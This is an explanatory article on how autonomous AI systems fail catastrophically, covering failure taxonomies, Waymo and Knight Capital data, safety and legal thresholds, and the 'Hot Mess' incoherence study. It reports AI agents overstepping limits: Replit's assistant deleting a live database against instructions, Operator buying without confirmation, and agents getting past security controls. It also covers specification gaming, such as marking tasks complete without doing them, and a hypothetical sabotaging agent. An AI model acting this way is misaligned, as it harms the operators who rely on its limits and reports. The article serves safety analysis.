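# Catastrophic failures of autonomous AI systems: how they arise, how design and containment limit them, and what the evidence shows

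## What does it mean for an autonomous AI system to fail?

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions with little human involvement between them. Examples include a car that drives itself through city traffic, a program that buys and sells shares, and software that follows instructions in plain English by operating other software. All of these systems fail sometimes. Most failures do little harm, such as when the car stops and waits or the program misses a trade, but a few do very large or permanent harm. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and, more recently, machine learning have worked to make those few rarer and less harmful. Their work depends on precise meanings for a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech, starting with "failure".

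Three systems illustrate these terms. The first is a driverless taxi like those that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs in American cities. The second is the order router of the brokerage Knight Capital, an automated program whose 45 minutes of runaway trading on 1 August 2012 eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. Few people would now call that router artificial intelligence, since it followed fixed rules, but it acted on its own at well over a thousand trades a second, and the way it failed does not depend on how intelligent it was. The third is an agent, an autonomous AI system that runs on a language model and acts through software tools, with permission to change the records in a company's database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case, in which the AI assistant of the coding platform Replit deleted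 a live database although its instructions forbade it.

How autonomous a system is depends largely on the people who deploy it. A company can have its database agent wait for an employee to approve each change, or it can let the same agent run all night and review the results in the morning. The agent is more autonomous in the second case because it does more between one point of human involvement and the next. Waymo's driverless taxis also have such points, because remote staff help cars that get stuck. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that staff did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four times per hundred rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. This figure counts the times a car got help, which may differ from the number of times it needed help. Points of human involvement limit autonomy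 only if the system does not proceed without the required human input. Rabanser and colleagues mention a purchase that Operator, an OpenAI agent, made without the confirmation its user was supposed to give.

The use of robotaxis is measured more exactly than the use of AI agents. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 American cities by late October 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. By early November it was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the research firm Sacra. Alphabet's chief executive said its cars had driven themselves over 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Companies use agents to modify code, manage databases and run long office workflows,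 but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) observe in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that operators rarely record how much these systems are used. They ask for public registries of deployed systems, task-hours and tool calls, without which accidents involving agents can be described but their rate can't be calculated.

### From fault to accident

The field of dependable computing distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech treats as much the same thing. Its standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which what the system delivers departs from what it should deliver. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a flaw in the code, and can lie dormant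 for years until some input activates it. Many errors never become failures, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it, or because a spare component makes up for it. An accident happens when a failure harms people, damages property or loses money.

Knight Capital's trading incident on 1 August 2012 progressed from fault to error to failure. The firm had left a defective function in its router that it no longer meant to use, and the fault stayed dormant while nothing called the function. In late July, while preparing for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed new code on the router incorrectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that when trading opened on 1 August, certain orders eligible for the new programme triggered the old function, and the router could no longer tell when the market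 had filled an order. This was the error, and its effects were still confined to Knight's own machines. The failure began when the router sent the first surplus order to the market. It kept sending orders for shares it had already traded, and according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

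Knight now held several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions. Safety engineers call such a state a hazard because it leads to harm if the surrounding conditions are unfavourable. If prices had moved in Knight's favour, the firm might have closed the positions with little loss. They did not, and the loss brought Knight close to bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

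When a component fails, its failure is a fault in whatever larger system contains it, and the chain can start again at that level. It therefore matters where we draw the boundary of "the system". Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and somebody carries out the wrong repair. The search tool, the model and the technician may each pass when tested separately, and the failure appears only when the boundary includes all three.

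Avižienis and colleagues say a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not properly describe what people wanted from it. The second kind of failure is a bigger problem for AI than for older software. One could imagine writing a full specification for a router, but nobody has written one for good driving or for "tidy up the customer records", so many of an agent's mistakes will involve requirements that its users left unsaid.

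### Failure modes, conditions and risk

A failure mode is a particular way a system can stop doing what it is meant to do. A self-driving taxi may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for a pedestrian who is not there. These modes have different causes, and fixing one can make the other worse. Pan and colleagues sort the failures of AI systems by level. A technical component can give a wrong output. The loop in which an agent acts and checks its work can break down, for example through endless retries. The agent's conduct can go beyond what anyone authorised, or the problem can lie in the network of systems and people around it. The Replit deletion was at least a failure of conduct, even though the database operation itself succeeded.

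Severity is how bad the harm is. Avižienis and colleagues define the ends of the scale by comparing the harm with the benefit of the service when it works. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. Where exactly to draw the line varies from field to field. Knight's failure was clearly catastrophic by this measure, because the company lost over $2 million for every customer order it was trying to fill.

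A failure's mode and severity mean little without the system's operating conditions, the circumstances for which engineers designed and tested it. In driving, these are called the operational design domain. Waymo's domain is partly geographic. In late October 2026 the company began adding nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas, extending its Los Angeles service down the coast as far as Torrance, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The domain also covers types of road, and earlier that year Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. A good record on city streets is weak evidence about performance on freeways, just as a database agent's record on a small test copy is weak evidence about how it will perform on the full database.

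Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there that quarter, so the rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, down from roughly 10 in the quarter before. The size of the fall depends on how exposure is measured. The rate per mile fell by about 40 per cent, but the rate per ride fell by only 29 per cent, by Hubbard's calculation, because the cars drove a larger share of their miles empty. Neither rate measures injuries, because the California regulator counts any contact, however slight.

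Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. Rabanser and colleagues use the classical form for agents, where a "violation" is a breach of some rule such as a ban on destructive operations:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity of the violations that occur, with a low-severity breach counted as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity breach in 10 per cent of its tasks, and another commits a high-severity breach in 2.5 per cent. Both have a risk of 0.025, but a company whose database is at stake would not consider them equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters. Their scale also gives the worst breach only four times the weight of the mildest, whereas a catastrophic failure in the sense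 of Avižienis and colleagues can be thousands of times worse than a minor one. Multiplying probability by severity is sound only if the severity scores cover as wide a range as the harms themselves.

### What a claim of reliability needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The claim "This agent is 99 per cent reliable" includes none of these and has no meaning on its own.

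Whether an agent has failed depends on how failure is defined. Suppose the database agent makes the right update but opens private salary records on the way. Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure, because they include unauthorised actions and privacy breaches regardless of the final result. They would count it as a success when an agent finds that its reasoning lacks support and passes the matter to a human. Someone who counts only finished tasks would score both cases the opposite way, and so would report a different reliability from the same log.

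Evidence about a system applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so when a developer changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow, the affected parts need testing again. For example, any record Knight's router had built up before late July 2012 came from different software than the version running on 1 August.

### Capability, reliability and safety

Showing that a system can do a task does not show that it will do it, or that it is safe to let it. Capability is whether a system can do a task at all. Most benchmarks measure capability, usually as an average success rate. Reliability is whether the system does the task every time, and safety concerns how bad the consequences are when it does not.

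Rabanser and colleagues define a measure of consistency that shows how reliability differs from capability. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. Two agents could both score 50 per cent on a benchmark but differ in consistency. If the first always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. If the second succeeds half the time on every task, *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. An employer can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but cannot predict when the second will fail. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability.

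Autonomy widens the gap. An agent that gets a nightly database job right 95 per cent of the time looks good in a demonstration. If failures are independent, its chance of getting through twenty nights without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. That may be tolerable if someone checks the job each morning, but if nobody checks until the end of the month, an early mistake can spread for weeks to everything that relies on the data.

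Usage of the term "safety" is less settled. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one dimension of reliability, though they score it separately, while Avižienis and colleagues make it an attribute in its own right, defined as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The second usage is clearer, because a system can have either quality without the other. A taxi that pulls over whenever its sensors disagree is unreliable but may still be quite safe. A trading program that works perfectly for years and then ruins its owner in a morning was reliable for those years but never safe. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, so a fail-safe system may still stop working.

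Failure-aware design and containment both aim for that kind of safety. In failure-aware design, engineers assume that the system will fail and decide in advance how it will detect the failure, what simpler behaviour it will fall back on and how it will recover. Containment sets limits outside the system on what it can reach, how much it can do and how far a failure can spread. Knight lacked such a limit on the account that received the runaway trades, because the firm had not connected that account to the automated controls on its total financial position. This was one of the shortcomings that Finance Magnates listed from the SEC's findings.

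## Which failures are catastrophic and not merely costly?

Nobody can guard against every failure equally, so each field with a long history of accidents has had to decide which failures justify the most expensive precautions. Some fields draw the line at one death and others at two, while two American states draw it at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured.

Civil aviation has the most explicit scheme. A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States must work out how its systems could fail, sort these "failure conditions" by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and show that the worse ones are rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, has five classes:

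| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
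| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure goes back to British regulators in the 1960s, who were drawing up rules for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which left an allowance of one in ten million. Later they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

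10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but an aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would have one catastrophic failure every ten million hours on average. The FAA also warns that its numbers are an aid to judgement, not goals for the accident rate. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience suggests the failure can happen.

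Besides meeting the numerical limit, designers must follow a rule that doesn't depend on probability. They must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. When the FAA proposed the current version of its regulations, it counted a set of events as one failure unless the manufacturer could show that they were independent, so two pumps that share a faulty valve do not count as two safeguards. This rule is easier to apply to AI than the numerical limit is. A company can often find out whether one mistake by its database agent would be enough to ruin the business, but showing by test that the mistake happens only once in a billion hours is much harder.

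Industrial plants use a similar scale. One of the example schemes in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, reserves "catastrophic" for multiple deaths and calls a single death "critical". Under the standard, engineers also give each protective function one of four "safety integrity levels". At the highest level, a function that works continuously may fail dangerously between once in 100 million hours and once in a billion hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) doesn't let companies claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The limit is one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for a control system that is not built as a safety system, and most AI agents run on software of that kind.

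Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of the industrial standard, carmakers instead rate a hazard by how bad the injuries could be, how much of the time the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how controllable it is. The top severity rating covers life-threatening or fatal injury, whether to one person or to several. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* describes controllability as the likelihood that a typical driver can act to prevent the injury. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so a fault rated moderate in an ordinary car may get the highest rating in a Waymo. Medical devices have the lowest threshold. IEC 62304, the standard for their software, puts software in the strictest of three classes if its failure could lead to one death or one serious injury. The class determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the software, so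 there is no target failure rate.

### The legal thresholds for AI

Lawmakers came to the question later and had different purposes. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to make the largest AI developers assess and publish their catastrophic risks. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, contains a definition with two tests. The first is size: a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The second is the kind of incident. The model must have done one of the following:

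- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition applies only to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The minimum number of victims was negotiated, since it was more than 100 people in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

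The law's list of qualifying incidents narrows its definition more than its numerical thresholds do. Suppose a hospital's agent, running on a frontier model, misread a unit of measurement and gave sixty patients a fatal dose. The death toll would meet the threshold, but the case would probably fall outside the definition, because an honest mistake is not murder or assault and the agent would not have evaded anyone's control. Most of the accidents that aviation engineers worry about are of this type, in which a machine does its job wrongly and nothing resembling a crime has occurred.

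New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition almost word for word. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds of more than fifty people and more than one billion dollars, and the same three kinds of incident. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

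The European Union's AI Act sets a far lower bar because its definition serves to trigger reports to the authorities. Article 3(49), quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines a "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance counts even a temporary impairment of a body function as serious harm to health, which would presumably include a broken arm. The OECD has a separate term for catastrophes, "AI disaster", which it keeps for serious incidents that disrupt a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

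Anyone who calls an AI failure catastrophic has to state the threshold, because definitions differ. If a driverless taxi crashed and killed its only passenger, the crash would be a serious incident under the European definition and would get the car industry's top severity rating. It would be hazardous on aviation's scale, one level below catastrophic, and would fall far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Knight Capital's loss injured nobody and was less than half of California's threshold for property damage.

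### What makes a failure catastrophic

Nearly every definition of a catastrophic failure includes the number of people harmed, but that number is a poor guide by itself. It matters at least as much whether anyone can undo the harm and whether anyone can stop it in time.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sort uses of agents mainly by whether the harm can be undone. Their "critical" tier is for irreversible harm and includes healthcare and critical infrastructure. Their "high" tier is for significant but recoverable harm and includes code deployment and the management of financial accounts. The principle is sound, but whole industries do not fit neatly into tiers. Knight's financial failure followed a code deployment, and the firm barely recovered. Syed and colleagues also rate the severity of some example failures, though they describe these ratings as illustrative.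 An agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old" is rated "high", while a cloud misconfiguration that leads to data loss is rated "critical". Either failure could deserve the other rating, depending on what copies of the data exist.

Suppose an agent that can change a company's database deletes every customer record at 3 p.m. If the staff copied the database at 2 a.m. that day and have practised restoring it, the company loses thirteen hours of changes and perhaps the rest of the day. If there is no copy, the company no longer knows who has paid, who is owed a delivery or how to reach its customers, and it may have to close. The severity of a deletion depends mostly on what surrounds the agent, so it can't be judged from a log of the agent's actions, which would be the same in both cases.

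Some cases between these look safe but aren't. If the agent has permission to delete the company's backup as well as the original data, one bad command can remove both. Under the aviation rule, that design is unacceptable however rarely the agent goes wrong, because a single failure can be catastrophic. The nightly copying may also have stopped without anyone noticing. Engineers call this a latent failure, and such failures were a main reason for the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the American rules. Under the old rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft that one hidden failure, combined with one more, could bring down. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Similarly, a backup that has stopped working does no harm until the agent deletes the original data, when the company's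 survival depends on having a working copy.

Money can also be a means of recovery. A large bank could have absorbed Knight's loss and carried on trading the next morning, but the loss used up most of the money Knight would have needed to recover.

Speed matters because human intervention takes time. At its average pace, Knight's runaway router would have made more than 400,000 trades even if an employee had noticed the problem, understood it and shut the router down within five minutes. Harm can also build up quickly when many identical cars fail at once. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a hypothetical driverless taxi company that updates all its cars to brake when they detect a face near the windscreen. Buses in several cities are carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, the taxis mistake the printed face for a pedestrian, and thousands of collisions follow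 before anyone traces the cause. Each collision might be minor, but the total is large because every car has the same fault and meets the same posters in the same week.

Harm can also become catastrophic slowly, if nobody notices it in time to intervene. In another of Arnold and Toner's invented cases, millions of Americans use a phone app to check their skin for cancer. Its developer trained and tested it mainly on people in northern Europe, and it misses cancers on dark skin. Researchers notice only after several years, by which time hundreds of Black patients have died. That is more deaths than most air crashes cause, but because they are spread over years, they might not count as the "single incident" that California's definition requires. Syed and colleagues are right to include, among their criteria for severity, whether anyone can detect a failure before it does harm.

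Finally, it matters who gets hurt. Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, and Knight's shareholders chose to own part of a trading firm, but a pedestrian can't avoid the risk by declining to use the product. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so if its system does a billion dollars of damage and the company is worth a hundred million, other people bear most of the loss. Its owners then have too little reason to prevent the largest failures, even if they judge their own interests correctly. Laws and regulators set thresholds for catastrophe partly for this reason.

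### Why averages mislead

Suppose a company runs two AI systems. One is a customer-service agent that issues about 10,000 mistaken refunds a year, at $1,000 each. The other is a trading program that in most years loses nothing but has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $1 billion. Their expected losses are equal:

refund agent: 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million a year

trading program: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year

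If the refund mistakes are independent of one another, the yearly total will rarely differ from $10 million by more than about 2 per cent. The company can budget for it, and can see from one month's accounts whether the agent is getting better or worse. The trading program costs either nothing or $1 billion in any given year, and if the company has reserves of $300 million, a $1 billion loss would bankrupt it.

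The record of past losses is misleading too. The trading program has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of getting through ten years without a loss. An auditor who compared the two systems after a decade would therefore probably find that the refund agent had cost $100 million and the trading program nothing, and would recommend the trading program. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the loss would have destroyed the company, so an audit of surviving companies would miss it.

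Expected loss is still the right measure for anyone who can take the same gamble many times and survive the losses. An insurer with enough capital could cover a thousand such programs at a thousand firms, pay out for ten disasters in a typical year, and charge each firm a little over $10 million. But this works only if the programs fail independently. If all thousand run on the same model and share the same flaw, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then face a thousand claims at once. This is a serious possibility with AI because many companies build their agents on the same few models.

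Real losses come in more than two sizes, and in some fields the largest dwarf all the others. Statisticians describe such losses as heavy-tailed. A common model is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some size *x* is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, the worst 1 per cent of failures account for 10 per cent of all the money lost. If α is 1.16, they account for more than half. At 1 or below, the average is infinite in theory, and in practice the observed average keeps jumping upwards as each new record loss arrives. Nobody has enough data to say which α fits the failures of AI agents. If it is low, though, a company that has seen a hundred failures may have learned very little about what the next thousand will cost, since most of the damage will come from a few events of a size it has not yet seen.

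For this reason, a limit on the worst case must be separate from any target for the average. Aviation sets a separate limit for each class of severity, so an airliner can't offset a catastrophic condition with fewer minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues likewise impose a hard constraint against any worsening in an agent's safety measures.

### Do threats to civilisation belong on the same scale?

Some writers on AI catastrophe mean something much larger than a plane crash or a bankruptcy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, analyse three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no possible recovery, and "permanent human disempowerment", in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over the future. All three are permanent, so a disaster that killed millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild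 and still governed themselves.

The argument for putting such outcomes on the same scale as other failures is that they are its extreme end. If a deletion is worse when there is no backup, the worst failure is one that leaves humanity no means of recovery. Safety engineering depends heavily on learning from accidents, as the FAA did when it revised its rules after accidents in which hidden failures had played a part. That is impossible if the first accident is final, so a scale that stopped at recoverable disasters would leave out the cases where foresight matters most. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disempowerment might not involve an accident. Institutions could hand over one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until nobody could take them back, and a definition that requires an incident would never apply. California's legislature went partway towards this view when it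 named "loss of control" among the dangers that led it to pass SB 53, although the law's threshold of fifty people is many orders of magnitude below the end of civilisation.

Arnold and Toner take the other approach and treat AI failures as accidents of a fairly familiar type. They think these accidents could still be serious. In one of their scenarios, a missile-defence system mistakes glare for an attack, fires its interceptors and provokes a Chinese strike. They trace all their cases to three ordinary causes: the system meets conditions it was not ready for, it pursues a goal that differs subtly from the intended one, or nobody can monitor and control it properly. The remedies they propose are also ordinary: shared records of accidents and near misses, safety research, and better standards and testing.

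The best argument for this approach is that familiar kinds of accidents happen, so people can count them, study them and check whether a remedy works. Resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, also does not require anyone to predict which failure will come. Working backups, for example, help against a careless agent, a malicious one and a fire in the server room. The path to extinction, by contrast, has many steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that little is known about them and give no probability for the whole path. A harmful process would have to start, have large effects in the world, spread, survive every attempt to stop it, and then prevent a population scattered across the planet from recovering. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence and that evidence for one does not support the rest.

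That concession weakens arguments that move directly from a deleted database to the end of humanity, but the lack of an estimate does not show that the larger risks are negligible. The two sides also disagree less about what to do than about what would be enough. Limiting what an agent can reach and keeping people who can take over its work help against both small and very large failures. The two sides disagree about whether society can safely wait for accidents and learn from them. That depends on whether early failures will be survivable and resemble later ones, which a good record with today's systems can't show.

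It seems reasonable to put all these outcomes on one scale of severity, ordered by how much can be recovered afterwards, and to use probability targets only where failures can be counted. Aviation can set a target of one in a billion per flight hour, but civilisation has no comparable unit for measuring such a rate. The ban on single failures needs no such measure and applies at every level of the scale. No single error, whether made by one system or by many copies of it, should be enough to cause an irreversible loss.

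## How does an error grow into a catastrophe?

Most errors stay small, but a few grow. Sometimes a single system keeps acting on its own mistake until the harm is large, and sometimes many systems fail together or cause one another to fail.

### Conditions outside the design

A system that learned from data tends to work well in situations like those in the data. In an unfamiliar situation, it usually still produces an answer, which may look no different from its usual ones. The system acts on that answer and then makes its next decision in a situation its designers considered even less.

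In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, and it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until too late to stop. One death is below aviation's threshold for a catastrophe, but the flaw was present in every car running that software.

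### A measurable goal that differs from the intended one

Developers can train and check a system only against something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to maximise email responses and does so by sending spam. They distinguish two such failures. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the measure while violating its purpose, as when an agent marks a task complete without solving it. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that happened to match the intended one during training but differs from it in use.

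Either way, an operator who watches the number of email responses will see a success, so the failure can continue until somebody outside complains.

A capable agent may also find a way to reach its goal that nobody thought to forbid. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses AI agents whose behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got past internal security controls to pursue their goals. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, doubts that "mistake" is the right word, because the agents were doing their work in ways that would seem unreasonable in a human colleague.

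### Acting on a false belief

Many automated systems keep an internal estimate of their situation and act as though it were true. If the estimate is wrong, every later action may be harmful, even if it would have been correct had the estimate been accurate.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Their flight-control software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, so the software pushed it down. When the pilots pulled the nose back up, the software pushed it down again. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but Hochstein cites the accidents as examples of a complex control system behaving unexpectedly and making a bad situation worse.

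With an agent, the false belief can come from the language model. Syed and colleagues note that an invented fact can lead to a wrong tool call, whose result then influences later steps. The false belief can also come from the agent's own notes. According to Pan and colleagues, a long-running agent depends on stored task lists, permissions and credentials, so its operators should record where each item came from and whether the agent may still act on it. Suppose an agent wrongly believes it is connected to a test copy of a database. It deletes a table, the database reports that the deletion succeeded, and the agent moves on to the next table. The database's replies don't contradict the agent's belief, because a deletion looks the same in a test copy as in the real database.

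### Errors that build up over a long task

A long task can also fail without any unusual mistake. If one failed step spoils the task, the chances multiply as they did for the nightly database job. With 99 per cent success at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, and a single failure ends the task. It would finish about 37 per cent of its 100-step tasks, and it would have less than an even chance of completing the first 69 steps. To finish 99 per cent of the tasks, it would need to succeed at 99.99 per cent of steps, making one-hundredth as many errors.

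This calculation assumes that nobody corrects an error. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten before it takes the next step, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the result is very different:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

However, checking also introduces errors. If the same check turns one in 200 correct steps into an error, the success rate drops to about 55 per cent. Some errors also cannot be undone, such as a payment to a thief or a deletion without a backup.

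The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but real errors cluster. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at step 3 may get the next fifty steps wrong, while an agent on a task with no difficult steps may make no errors at all. The average success rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of success on long tasks unless the developer also knows where the errors occur and how many the agent recovers from.

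An unfinished task is seldom a catastrophe. The danger is greater when an agent continues after an error and each step changes something that later steps rely on. For example, an agent merging duplicate customer records might combine the records of two different people at step 12. Even if every later step works correctly, the agent may then send one person's refund to the other at step 40 and close the wrong account at step 70.

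### The "Hot Mess" study

A powerful AI system might fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or it might fail in a different way each time. These possibilities call for different precautions. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, more like a "hot mess" than the single-minded machines in many accounts of AI risk. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, made this idea measurable.

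They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance is the scatter of answers around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and approaches 1 if its errors are all inconsistent.

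Software tests give the simplest case. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a share *p* of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then

error = 1 − *p*

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

error-incoherence = variance / error = *p*

On a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that never passes scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. For a set of tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. For multiple-choice questions, they use a related formula based on the probability the model gives each option.

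The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and 500 real software problems (SWE-bench). The models also answered questions on topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their training goals. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

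In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the curved-surface experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

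When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that this is often impractical for an agent, because the world does not return to its starting state between attempts. Variance also tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, as in the calculation for the 100-step task.

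Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than the evidence. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model that made almost no errors could score as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM also objects that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the study more or less assumes models don't deceive their developers.

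In a reply, the study's side accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts, that the experiments had not measured whether errors are consistent within a single attempt, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

An agent can be inconsistent across attempts but consistent within each one, and this difference matters a great deal for safety. For example, an agent might sabotage its owner's database in one run out of ten, working steadily towards that end for hours. On a test of whether the database survives, its error-incoherence would be 0.9, even though it pursued a wrong goal from beginning to end in the run where it sabotaged the database.

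The finding about reasoning length holds up better, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter in answers would then be a property of the questions and reveal little about the models.

The study supports a narrower conclusion, that when current models fail at long tasks, they often fail differently each time. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and a second attempt after a failure may well work. The results are no reassurance about badly chosen goals, because Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between what the developers trained for and what they wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect it to account for most of the errors of more capable models, since greater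 capability removes other kinds of error but not this one.

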